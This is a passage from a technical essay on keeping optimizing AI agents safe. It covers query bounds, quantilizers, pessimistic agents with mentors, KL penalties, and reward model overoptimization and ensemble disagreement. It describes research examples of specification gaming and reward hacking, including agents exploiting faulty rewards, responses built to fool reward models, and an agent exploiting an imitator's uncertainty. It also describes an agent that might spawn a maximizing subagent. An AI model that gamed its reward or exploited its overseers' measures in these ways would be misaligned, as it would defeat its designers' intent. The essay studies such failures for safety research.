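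They also assumed that the agent can measure exactly how similar two situations are. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk, but if the danger jumps at 3 millimetres, a good description must place them far apart. The agent needs a flawless way to recognize unfamiliar situations, which nobody has, though it doesn't have to build such a description. A description based on appearance would fail on Soares's puppets, because it would place them right next to happy people.

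### What a strong search does to these guarantees

*Smoothness* limits how much the inputs can concentrate on unusual cases. A distribution of inputs is σ-smooth if no set of inputs is more than 1/σ times as likely under it as under some fixed reference distribution. If σ = 1, the two distributions are the same. If σ = 0.01, a type of situation that makes up 1 in 10,000 reference cases can make up at most 1 in 100 of the agent's cases. The distribution can change from step to step and can depend on what the agent has done, as long as it stays within this limit.

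The result applies to a planner if each input is the plan its search selects, the two actions are to carry out that plan or drop it, and the base distribution is the reference. If the search draws *N* plans and keeps the best, the winner can belong to a given set only if at least one of the draws does. The probability of that is at most *N* times the probability for a single draw, so σ is at least 1/*N*, and it can be that low. In the earlier example where ambiguous plans outranked all others, drawing 100 plans made an ambiguous winner almost exactly 100 times as likely as with a single draw.

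The guarantee therefore depends directly on optimization pressure. The 2025 bounds add 1/σ to the VC dimension, so searching 1,000 plans is like having up to 1,000 more dimensions of policy to learn. Even if a single number described each plan, the bound would allow a question at every step until about 10^12 steps had passed. With ten numbers, it would do so until about 10^66. An agent that computes the exact best plan instead of sampling may always choose a plan with zero probability under the reference distribution, and then no positive σ works. Quantilizers, which choose at random from a top share of ordinary plans, would keep σ above a fixed level.

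Designers could avoid this problem in two ways. One is to use a class with a finite Littlestone dimension, for which the guarantee needs no smoothness. A class of a million candidate policies has a Littlestone dimension of at most 19, however extreme the plans are. The other is to use the plans that the search selects as the reference distribution, which the 2025 paper lets designers choose. If the search always worked in the same way, σ would be 1 however hard the agent searched. But each answer changes how the agent scores its plans, so a search guided by those scores will move on to different plans. Giving the agent more computing power would have the same effect. The designers would also need to know the distribution of winning plans before the agent had learned enough to produce it.

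### When the correct hypothesis is missing

All the bounds so far on the number of questions rely on realizability, the assumption that the agent's list includes the correct hypothesis, or the mentor's policy in the work of Plaut and colleagues. Suppose the agent in the two-feature example has overlooked a third feature *z*, such as harm to bystanders, and the true value of a plan is (*x* + *y*)/2 − *z*. In all past data, *z* was zero. The agent asks about a plan with *x* = 10, *y* = 0 and *z* = 4, and people truthfully say that it is worth 1. The agent concludes that *w* = 0.1. It has only one hypothesis left, so it finds no more disagreement and never asks again. It will value a plan with *x* = 0, *y* = 10 and *z* = 20 at 9, but the plan is worth −15.

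A second question would probably have revealed the mistake. If the agent had asked about a plan with *x* = 0, *y* = 10 and *z* = 0, it would have expected the answer 9 and heard 5. No hypothesis on its list would fit both answers, which would prove that the correct one was missing. But an agent that asks only when its hypotheses disagree has no reason to ask this question. The agents in the Plaut papers are less prone to this problem because they ask at random steps and in unfamiliar situations, even if all their policies agree. Their random questions could reveal that no policy in the class fits the mentor, although the proofs do not cover what should happen next.

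Li, Littman and Walsh left learning without realizability as an open problem. Szita and Szepesvári (2011) addressed it in *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* by allowing the best available hypothesis to be somewhat wrong. They proved that an efficient learner of this kind would still make an efficient reinforcement learning agent, but that learning can become "substantially slower", even for simple problems.

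The slowdown can be exponential in a related problem. *Agnostic Q-learning with Function Approximation in Deterministic Systems* (2020) considers agents that estimate the long-term value of each action as a weighted sum of *d* features. Earlier work had proved that if the true values are exactly such a sum, a modest number of trial runs is enough to find the best policy. If the true values differ from such a sum by more than a small threshold, any method may need exponentially many trial runs to find even a nearly optimal policy. The threshold shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, so agents that use more features can tolerate less error. The result does not carry over directly, because these agents learn by acting rather than by asking people, but it does show that an almost realizable problem can take far more trial runs than a realizable one.

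Designers can reduce the risk by giving the agent more hypotheses, and this can require surprisingly few questions. If the agent is unsure which of *k* classes contains the correct hypothesis, it can run a separate KWIK learner for each class. It asks a question whenever one of the learners can't make a prediction or two of their predictions differ, and it drops any learner whose prediction turns out to be wrong. The number of questions is at most the sum of the learners' individual bounds plus *k* − 1. For example, ten classes that need 100 questions each would together need at most 1,009. But this helps only if the designers have thought of the class that contains the correct hypothesis.

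The number of questions also depends on how the features combine. If the values of 100 features add up, 100 exact answers are enough. If every pair of features can also interact (for example, freedom might matter more when people are healthy), the number rises to 5,050. If any combination of present and absent features can have a value of its own, there are 2^100 combinations, and the agent again has to ask about each kind of plan separately.

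New capabilities add features too. An agent that learns to edit genes or design financial products can make plans that differ in ways its earlier questions did not cover. Even in the easiest case, with exact answers and features whose values add up, each new feature that matters requires another question. If the agent gains one such feature every 100 decisions, it must keep asking at least one question per 100 decisions, so its query rate never approaches zero. The Plaut guarantees do not apply to this case because they assume a fixed class of policies and a fixed number of dimensions.

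## The reply that agents should not, or do not, search for extremes

If new capabilities keep adding features that matter, an agent that looks for the best possible plan may have to ask questions indefinitely. Designers could instead try to build an agent that rarely favours ambiguous plans. One way is to limit how far its search can stray from ordinary plans. Some researchers also claim that the argument about strong search does not apply to realistic agents, because such agents never rank all possible plans by a score.

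### Choosing at random from the better plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a limit on search called the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, describes it as a compromise between a person and an agent that maximizes expected value. It starts from a base distribution, such as the plans a person might produce, and works in three steps:

1. It ranks the plans by expected value.
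2. It keeps the highest-ranked plans that together make up a fraction *q* of the base distribution.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base frequencies.

With *q* = 1, the agent imitates the base distribution. As *q* approaches zero, its choice approaches the best plan in the base distribution.

If the agent keeps a plan with base frequency *p*, the plan's probability rises to *p*/*q*, because the frequencies of the kept plans add up to *q* and must be scaled up to add to 1. If the agent drops the plan, its probability is zero. The same limit holds when we add up all the plans of some type, so a type with base frequency *p* has a probability of at most *p*/*q*.

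In the earlier example, one ordinary plan in 10,000 was ambiguous. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 picks an ambiguous plan at most 1% of the time, even if every ambiguous plan outranks every other plan. If it asks a person whenever its chosen plan is ambiguous, it asks at most 1% of the time, however much computing power it has.

The same reasoning limits harm that nobody has thought of. If each plan has some hidden cost that is never negative, the expected cost of a quantilizer's choice is at most 1/*q* times that of a plan drawn from the base distribution. MIRI's examples are a factor of 10 for *q* = 0.1 and 100 for *q* = 0.01. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected value. The guarantee limits each plan's probability to *p*/*q*, where *p* is its probability under the base distribution, so the best an agent can do is give the top plans exactly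 that much.

Unlike the guarantees about asking questions, the quantilizer's guarantee does not require the correct value hypothesis to be on the agent's list. If every hypothesis wrongly approves of tiny artificial smiles, a quantilizer will still almost never make them, as long as people almost never would. But the base distribution must be safe. Taylor and colleagues considered finding a suitable one the main difficulty, because designers need a distribution from which a random plan is safe but a random plan in the top 1% is likely to accomplish the task.

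A quantilizer is also very unlikely to propose useful plans that people almost never produce. If a researcher would think of a certain cure only once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 will propose it at most once in ten million. Designers can lower *q*, but that weakens the guarantee by the same factor. The simplest way to build a quantilizer is to draw many plans and score them, and this becomes very slow when *q* is small. With *q* at one in a trillion, the agent would need to score about a trillion plans to find one good enough.

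The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many decisions. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions separately with *q* = 0.01 can make some sequences of actions 10^20 (100^10) times as likely as they were. Quantilizing the whole sequence at once keeps the factor at 100, but the agent can then improve each decision only slightly.

Limiting each decision separately can fail. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each choice a probability of one half, so the program can at most double the probability of either. But suppose another computer records the choices as ones and zeros and runs the file after a million minutes. The program could then use its trades to write the code of a dangerous AI, even though each trade would look ordinary.

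### When a partial search does better than imitation

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out when quantilizing gives the best guarantee. In this model, a plan's true value is its score plus a hidden part. The only assumption linking the hidden part to human behaviour is that its average over human demonstrations is at least −*k*. This assumes that people may leave something out of the score but mostly get it right when they do the task themselves.

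Suppose the hidden part can only reduce a plan's value. Then a quantilizer's average true value is at least its average score minus *k*/*q*. If the demonstrations' scores are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, and *k* = 1, imitation guarantees an average true value of at least 9. Sampling from the top half raises the average score to 14 and the maximum average hidden loss to 2, so the guarantee rises to 12. Sampling from the top tenth lowers it to 8.8, and with the top hundredth the average true value could be as low as −77. In this example, a mild search improves the guarantee, but a stronger one soon makes it worse than imitation's.

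Quantilizing loses this advantage under other assumptions. If the hidden part can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either imitating people or maximizing the score gives a better guarantee. If it can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad, only pure imitation guarantees anything, because a quantilizer could keep hidden harms in the demonstrations while losing the hidden benefits that balance them.

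*When to use quantilization*, a related essay, argues that it is also not enough to subtract a penalty for unusual plans from the score and pick the plan with the best total. An agent that does this usually settles on a single plan, which might contain all the hidden loss. A quantilizer avoids this by choosing at random.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks where the score did not fully match what the designer wanted. In one, a car had to get out of a valley and reach a finish line, but the score measured how far right it was. An agent that maximized the score parked on the right-hand hill. In another, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards but was scored on leaning forwards, so it fell over. In the third, a pinball player could earn points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer did not want.

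The quantilizers trained on the top-scoring share of human demonstrations (901 for the car, 3,835 for the hopper and 380 for pinball). On all three tasks, they achieved more of what the designer wanted than the maximizing agents did. But they clearly improved on plain imitation only on the hopper, and only with *q* = 0.01. On the other two tasks, they did somewhat worse. The theory gave a guarantee only for pinball. These results are better evidence for limiting the search than for searching at all, since plain imitation usually did about as well or better.

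*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gives a more favourable result. Its agents moved around a grid with one, two or four goal tiles worth 0.9 each, and a faulty tile that reported a reward of 1 but was worth nothing. After a million steps, a standard learning agent was spending nearly all its time on the faulty tile. A quantilizing agent received similar reported rewards but much more true reward, though its results varied more. This was probably because good tiles were at least as common as faulty ones. An agent that divided its time equally among the high-scoring tiles would earn a true reward of 0.72 per step with four goal tiles and 0.45 with one. If faulty tiles greatly outnumbered good ones, choosing at random among the high-scoring tiles would help very little.

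### Leaving out doubtful cases

Designers can also restrict what counts as success. Taylor and colleagues wanted agents to have *conservative concepts*, which exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases. They imagined showing a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and asking it to make a screwdriver. If the system learned the simplest concept that fits the examples, it might make an extremely tiny screwdriver because that is cheap to make. The narrowest possible concept would include only the 10,000 screwdrivers it had seen, so it could make nothing new. People want a concept between these two, so that the system makes a fairly average screwdriver.

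They suggested defining a conservative concept as the set of instances that are unambiguously positive. Here, that means an object counts only if it is positive under every hypothesis consistent with the data. This excludes Soares's animatronic puppets if at least one of those hypotheses requires a brain, but not if they are all based only on appearance.

Other methods have their own problems. A system that looks for the object its classifier is most confident about tends to find strange objects that fool the classifier. Designers can label some of these objects and retrain the classifier, but people may find them hard to judge, and the retrained classifier usually has more errors of the same kind. Requiring new objects to be indistinguishable from the examples may be too strict, because noticing a slightly wrong shade of paint can be much easier than mixing the right one. Taylor and colleagues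 were not sure that a single natural notion of a conservative concept exists.

Worst-case choice applies a similar idea to values. In the two-feature example, where the weight *w* on *x* is unknown, a plan's lowest possible value is the smaller of *x* and *y*. An agent that maximizes that lowest value picks a plan with *x* = *y* under all three of the limits considered earlier. On the quarter disc, mean-value choice picks the same plan, so worst-case choice does not reduce the mean value.

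Worst-case choice lowers the score a lot under the limit √*x* + √*y* ≤ √*r*, where specializing scores higher than compromising. The table compares it with mean-value choice and with an agent that learns *w* by asking a person before choosing. The scores are calculated with every *w* equally likely and do not include any loss from asking.

| Method | Plan | Average value | Lowest possible value |
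|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-value choice | (*r*, 0) or (0, *r*) | 0.5*r* | 0 |
| Worst-case choice | (0.25*r*, 0.25*r*) | 0.25*r* | 0.25*r* |
| Asking first | the better corner | 0.75*r* | 0.5*r* |

Worst-case choice removes all the disagreement here without the agent asking any questions, but the agent gets only a third of what it could have had by asking. In other cases, the disagreement remains. If one plan is worth 4 under every hypothesis and another is worth 5 under one hypothesis and 100 under another, the agent picks the second plan, even though its value differs by 95 between hypotheses. Worst-case choice avoids plans that might turn out badly, but hypotheses can disagree about a plan's value even when the plan is good under all of them.

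### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter combined worst-case choice with asking for help. Their agent is an idealized learner with a long, possibly infinite list of *world models*. Each model predicts what the agent will observe and how much reward it will receive. The agent assigns each model an initial probability and updates it as evidence comes in.

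To choose an action, the agent ranks its models by probability and takes models from the top until their total probability exceeds a level β that the designers set. Suppose β is 95% and the models have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 12% and 3%. The agent considers the first three, which total 97%. A policy's *pessimistic value* is its lowest expected reward under any of these three models, and the agent finds the policy with the highest pessimistic value. Raising β makes the agent more cautious, because it has to consider less likely models.

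Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter gave it a mentor who can act in its place. At each step, the agent samples one world model and one model of the mentor according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. It lets the mentor act if this value exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random margin. It also does so if its pessimistic value is zero, the lowest possible reward, which means that every available policy might be a disaster.

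Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it asks the mentor for help approaches zero. They could not say how long this takes. In a general environment the agent may fall into a trap that it cannot escape, so no learner can guarantee a limit on its total losses after a given number of steps. Plaut and colleagues later proved such limits by assuming more about how one situation resembles another.

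Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. For any such event that is not too complex for the agent's models to represent, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The proof uses a world model that matches reality until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever. The agent cannot rule this model out before the event happens, so if β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers. Any plan that causes the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent either does something else or hands the decision to its mentor.

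The probability of failure is at most (1 − β)/(*cw*), where *w* is the agent's initial probability for the true world model and *c* is the ratio of the zero-reward model's initial probability to *w*. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while would help, because the agent could learn a lot about the world before making its own decisions. If this raised *w* to 0.5, a β of 0.999995 would be enough.

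The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing a new kind of disaster may also leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor. It can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between "heads", worth 1, and "tails", worth ½. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

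Nobody could build this agent as described, because it would need far too much computation. The design also assumes that the true world model is on the agent's list. But the list can be enormous, because the agent can act safely without first ruling out most of the wrong models.

### Staying close to a learned imitator

Designers of language models use a limit that takes less computation. They first train a model to predict human text, then train it further to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty depends on the *KL divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of producing an output to the original's, averaged over the new model's outputs. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues wrote in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that all the leading language models of the time used this method.

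A limit on this average is weaker than a quantilizer's limit on every plan. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 can have a KL divergence of at most the natural logarithm of 100, or about 4.6. An agent limited only by that same maximum KL divergence could choose a type of plan with a base frequency of one in 10,000 about 57% of the time, whereas the quantilizer could choose it at most 1% of the time.

Designers can get something closer to a quantilizer by rewarding an output for its rank among the original model's outputs instead of for its score. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) trains models this way. Training makes only the top 23% of the original model's outputs more likely with a penalty weight of 0.1, the top 5% with 0.01, and the top 1% with 0.001. In the method's ideal solution, no output becomes more than about ten, a hundred or a thousand times as likely, respectively. These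 are also the limits for quantilizers with *q* set to the penalty weight. The top-ranked output earns the same reward however far its score exceeds the others.

But all these limits measure distance from the learned model, while people want the agent to stay close to the trusted person the model imitates. Cohen and colleagues proved that the penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the model is a Bayesian predictor, which spreads its probability over many hypotheses about what the person would do. According to a summary of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, such a predictor allows unlikely actions in uncertain settings, and a reward-seeking agent will exploit this.

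A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that in some unfamiliar situation, the imitator assigns a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that the person would press a certain button at every step. The person would actually press it with probability one in ten, independently at each step. If the agent keeps pressing the button, the imitator updates on each press as if the person had made it, and so assigns a higher probability to the next one. After a thousand presses, the agent's divergence from the real person is about 2,300, but its total divergence from the imitator is still at most 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million. Presses after the first few add almost nothing to the divergence from the imitator.

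Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning to see whether the result might matter in practice. They thought the systems of the time were too weak to show the predicted failure precisely, but found evidence that it is plausibly relevant. The experiment is therefore weaker support than the theorem, which itself assumes an idealized imitator.

They proposed replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The new rule would also exclude actions that the trusted person might not take, so the agent could not benefit from the imitator's ignorance. The proposal is still theoretical. It resembles earlier work on cautious imitation by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, in which an imitator starts out knowing nothing and sometimes asks the person to demonstrate. If an event would have been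 unlikely with the person in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator is also bounded, and the requests for demonstrations quickly become rarer. An agent built this way is safer because it does not try to earn more reward than the person does.

### Whether agents rank plans in the first place

Quantilizers and pessimistic agents restrain a search for the highest score. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that designers should not build agents that search all plans for the highest-scoring one, and that people do not think this way either. He imagined a mother who can make her son care either about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work or about working hard. The first son would have a reason to look for flaws in her judgment, since he would benefit from them, but the second would not, because fooling her would not get any work done.

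In a story by Turner, the second son is at school when he hears his friends discussing a video game and predicts that the conversation will distract him in his mathematics class. He wants to learn, so he looks for an excuse to leave and asks one of them about the homework. He compares a few options and chooses one that seems good, but he never tries to find the plan he would rate highest out of all possible plans.

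An agent like this can also decide what to think about. Turner gave the example of someone who wants to help a brother. If they rated a trillion ways of helping him and carried out the highest-rated one, they might well pick a terrible plan, as the optimizer's curse predicts. But someone who knows this and cares about the brother would not choose plans that way. Turner concluded that an imperfect grasp of someone's values does not have to end in disaster, even for a much more intelligent agent.

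The argument relies on introspection and on a story that Turner called speculative. Turner later described the presentation of the brother example as somewhat confused. Turner accepted that the second son can be fooled, for instance by someone who controls what he sees, and claimed only that the son does not look for ways to fool himself.

In "Edge instantiation", Yudkowsky had already described how an agent that does not maximize overall could still choose extremes. Suppose an agent accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of filling a cauldron. Pouring in four buckets of water and flooding the room both qualify. If the part of the agent that suggests plans prefers those that take up the least disk space, and flooding the room takes less space to describe, the agent will flood the room. Yudkowsky argued that one strongly optimizing stage is enough to produce an extreme plan if the other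 stages accept it. The agent might also build a second agent that does maximize, since that could be an easy way to get an acceptable result.

A quantilizer has some protection against this last problem because, as MIRI points out, it will rarely hand its work to a maximizer if people would rarely do so. But its guarantee depends on its base distribution, and a strong search inside the process that produces that distribution would undermine the guarantee.

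The same applies to Turner's agent. Suppose it compares only ten plans before acting, but each is the best of 10,000 that some unconscious process considered. The agent has in effect searched 100,000 plans. If one plan in 10,000 is strange and strange plans rank highest at both stages, it will almost certainly choose a strange one. Whether this happens depends on how the agent generates its ideas, which neither Turner's story nor Yudkowsky's example can settle. Yudkowsky showed only that a mild agent might contain a strong search.

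Ambiguity can remain even if no stage searches hard. The son who wants to work hard may still face a case that his idea of hard work does not cover, such as whether to let a computer do his homework. But nothing would push such an agent systematically towards these cases, so its query rate would depend mainly on how often it met new situations.

### The price of familiar plans

People want advanced agents partly because they hope for plans nobody would have thought of. How much they lose by restricting an agent to familiar plans depends on how the value of plans is distributed. The table shows a quantilizer's average score when scores in the base distribution are normally distributed, and the highest possible probability that it chooses a type of plan with a base frequency of one in 10,000.

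| *q* | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Highest probability of the rare type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 10% |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 100% |

Lowering *q* from 0.01 to 0.0001 raises the average score by about half, but every plan the agent chooses might then be of the rare type. For a task like this, an agent can stay close to ordinary plans and still get most of the benefit.

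If a few plans are far better than the rest, as may be true in scientific discovery, a cautious choice of *q* would give up most of what an agent could achieve. Suppose the share of plans that score above *s* is 1/*s*², for any *s* above 1. Most plans then score between 1 and 2, but the average score of a quantilizer's choice is 20 with *q* = 0.01 and 200 with *q* = 0.0001.

Designers might avoid some of the loss by asking for familiar results but allowing unfamiliar methods. People can recognize a won game of chess or a world without malaria even if they don't understand the steps that led there. This lets an agent do things no person could, but it also removes the limit on the agent's methods, which might cause unexpected harm.

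*When to use quantilization* lists four conditions under which a quantilizer would be worth using. The task must need only a modest improvement on human performance. The designers must have put everything important into either the score or the demonstrations. The agent must not make rare but enormous benefits less likely. And the score must rise steeply enough among fairly common plans to justify departing from imitation. The essay leaves open whether any important task meets all four.

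## Whether learned reward models disagree where optimization finds their errors

An agent that limits its search gives up some of the best plans. It could keep them by searching freely and asking a person about plans on which its value hypotheses disagree, but this would work only if two conditions hold. First, optimization has to raise disagreement, or the agent will seldom notice that it has reached unfamiliar cases. Second, disagreement has to be high on the plans the agent is wrong about, or it won't ask about them.

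Researchers have tested both conditions on language models, which are often trained on scores from reward models. If disagreement between reward models stayed flat as optimization pressure rose, that would be evidence against the claim that a strong search keeps finding ambiguous plans. There would also be less reason to hope that an uncertain agent will ask before making the worst errors if all the reward models shared those errors.

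### Measuring the errors with a gold model

To measure a reward model's errors, researchers need to know the true value of each response, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model. Later studies have copied their experiment, which works as follows:

1. A language model writes pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the gold model marks the one it scores higher.
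2. A smaller "proxy" reward model trains on these comparisons.
3. The researchers optimize a language model against the proxy's scores.
4. They score the resulting responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Gao and colleagues used 100,000 comparisons, holding back a tenth for testing. They optimized using reinforcement learning with PPO and using best-of-*N*, which draws *N* responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, like the earlier search through *N* plans.

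They measured optimization by the KL divergence between the optimized model and the starting model. For best-of-*N* this is ln *N* − (*N* − 1)/*N*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses and 10 for 60,000. If *d* is the square root of the divergence, the gold score follows these curves closely:

- *d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*N*
- *d*(α − β ln *d*) for reinforcement learning

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*N* formula using data for up to 1,000 responses, and then confirmed it with up to 60,000.

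Researchers call the falling part of the curve *overoptimization*. Regressional Goodhart alone cannot explain the fall, because the gold score would never fall if the proxy's errors were independent normal noise. Larger proxies and more training comparisons gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance and it exploited the proxy no more. This is mildly reassuring, although the study compared only two sizes.

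KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization methods. For the same improvement, reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model than best-of-*N* did. A well-aimed change can also alter a model's behaviour a great deal while producing only a small KL divergence.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that where the peak falls must depend on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on, so designers with little data should stop optimizing sooner.

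Recent evidence suggests that overoptimization is uncommon when the search is short. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 combinations of a task and a learned reward model, with 32 responses to each prompt. More searching rarely made the results worse, and when it did, the task was always writing code. But 32 responses are a weak test for rare flaws. The paper proves that when a search chooses among *N* responses, a flaw confined to the top share δ of responses can change the average true score by at most *N*δ times the score's range. If a flaw affects only the top 0.1%, the limit for 32 responses is about 3% of the range. A search through thousands could select a flawed response almost every time.

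### Ensembles as sets of hypotheses

Measuring disagreement requires more than one reward model, so researchers train an *ensemble* of several reward models on the same data, each with a different random seed. The seed determines the random starting values of some parameters and the order of the training examples. Each model in the ensemble serves as a hypothesis consistent with the data.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built the most thorough set of reward models. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained each one as a reward model five times for each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, replying helpfully as an assistant, and writing factually accurate news summaries. Accuracy on held-out data varied by only about one percentage point among the 25 reward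 models for each size and task.

These models fit the data only loosely. The largest ones predicted people's choices between Reddit summaries about 71% of the time, and people's judgments are too inconsistent for any rule to predict all of them. The models are still comparable to data-consistent hypotheses because ordinary data give no good reason to prefer one model to another.

Such an ensemble may greatly understate the range of rules that fit the data. Networks with the same architecture and training data tend to learn similar features, so a rule that this kind of network rarely learns will be missing from the ensemble even if it fits every example. High disagreement in an ensemble is therefore good evidence that the data support more than one answer, but low disagreement is weak evidence that they support only one.

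Models with more varied origins disagree more. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared how ten openly available reward models ranked one-word answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The answers they ranked best and worst differed starkly, even between models from the same developer. The models were trained on different data, so some of their disagreement may reflect real differences between the people or systems that supplied the judgments.

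### How disagreement changes under optimization

Eisenstein and colleagues used one reward model to choose the best of *N* responses and then scored that response with the others. The table gives the average scores for the largest models on Reddit summaries.

| Responses searched | Score from the model that chose | Score from models with the same pretraining | Score from models with different pretraining | Gap between the first and last scores |
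|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.25 | 1.16 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 2.16 | 2.00 | 1.81 | 0.35 |
| 64 | 2.88 | 2.63 | 2.35 | 0.53 |

Disagreement clearly rises with optimization pressure, as the argument about strong search would lead us to expect, though each doubling of the search adds less than the last. But at every search length, the gain as scored by the models with different pretraining is still about 76% of the gain as scored by the choosing model. We would expect this from correlated bell curves, where harder selection increases both the disagreement and the value of the result. In Alexander's terms, these reward models diverge like grip strength and arm strength rather than like train lines, at least in searches of this size.

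Eisenstein and colleagues also counted how often two models would pick the same response. Models with different pretraining agreed 78% of the time when choosing between two responses, but only 26% of the time when choosing among 64. This drop is weaker evidence than the widening gap in scores, because chance agreement also fell, from 50% to under 2%, and two models can pick different responses that are about equally good.

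Reinforcement learning optimizes more strongly. During reinforcement learning on Reddit summaries, the average correlation between the reward models' rankings fell, especially when the penalty for diverging from the starting model was small. Part of the drop could be because training made the responses more alike, which left smaller differences to rank them by.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a language model with PPO on the average score of five small reward models and measured the reward models' disagreement by the variance of their scores. The variance almost tripled during training. When they deliberately made a quarter of the reward models' training labels wrong, to imitate human inconsistency, the variance started much higher and grew about 2.5 times.

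This matters because the language model was training on an average, which is a form of mean-value choice. In the two-feature example, this choice removed all disagreement on the quarter disc but maximized it under the limit that rewarded specializing. Real reward models seem to fall between these cases. The typical spread between scores grows with the square root of the variance, so it rose by about 60 to 70%. That would take many responses over a fixed threshold, but it is far from the unlimited growth in the worked example.

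Designers can also slow the growth of disagreement by penalizing it. When the data contained wrong labels, penalizing the variance limited its increase to about 20%. An agent trained this way would have much less reason to ask. That is good if it has found responses that are well understood, but it might instead have found errors that the whole ensemble shares.

A search aimed at disagreement can find far more of it. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write responses that one reward model would score above average and a second would score very low. They attacked three of the best reward models of the time, which had up to 340 billion parameters. One gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, another to long text with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed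 that the attack had worked in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the reward model.

Ordinary optimization found such errors much less often. When Bukharin and colleagues trained a model on the reward alone for three times the optimal duration, it fooled the same three reward models in only 18% to 24% of cases. In a similar test with a gold model, they found that many of the trained model's responses were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. Responses on which reward models disagree sharply evidently exist in large numbers, but a search for high reward does not necessarily reach them. A stronger search might reach them, since their scores were high enough for it to select them.

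### Whether disagreement marks the errors

Rising disagreement helps an agent only if it indicates where the scores are wrong. Early results were discouraging. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used an ensemble to choose which pairs of summaries people should compare, and found no significant advantage over choosing without one. On synthetic data, where the errors were measurable, disagreement correlated with them more strongly as the ensemble grew, but only weakly even at best.

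Good uncertainty estimates can still correlate only weakly with squared error, because a very uncertain score may happen to be right. *POETS* (2026), which presents a method for training ensembles of language models, compares an ensemble's variance with its squared error and notes that even perfect estimates would not give a correlation of 1. Suppose each error is normally distributed with exactly the variance that the ensemble predicts. If these variances have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the correlation is *s*/√(3*s*² + 2*m*²). This is always below 0.58, and is about 0.30 when *s* is half of *m*. *POETS* reports that its own ensemble is well calibrated by this standard.

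The relationship also depends on which responses researchers examine. Bukharin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.05 between their measure of disagreement and the gold score on ordinary responses, and −0.70 on responses from their attack. Disagreement seems to predict the gold score poorly when it is low for every response, and much better when it is very high for some. This is encouraging for an agent that asks only when disagreement exceeds a threshold, because it doesn't need to rank the responses below it.

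But this result is only indirect evidence that reward models disagree where the proxy is wrong. The gold score measures how good a response is, not how wrong the proxy is about it, and an ambiguous response can be excellent. The disagreement measure also subtracts several times the second model's score from the first's, so a high value partly reflects a low score from the second model. And because the search looked for disagreement, it could not find errors that both models made.

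They then added about 1,000 of these responses to the reward model's training data, labelling each as worse than an ordinary response without asking anyone to compare them. After two rounds, the attack stopped working, and language models could train with the new reward model for about three times as long before their quality began to fall. A small number of well-chosen labels therefore removed many errors of the kind that disagreement reveals.

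Another way to test whether disagreement marks errors is to penalize it and see whether the true score improves. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores:

- The mean of the scores.
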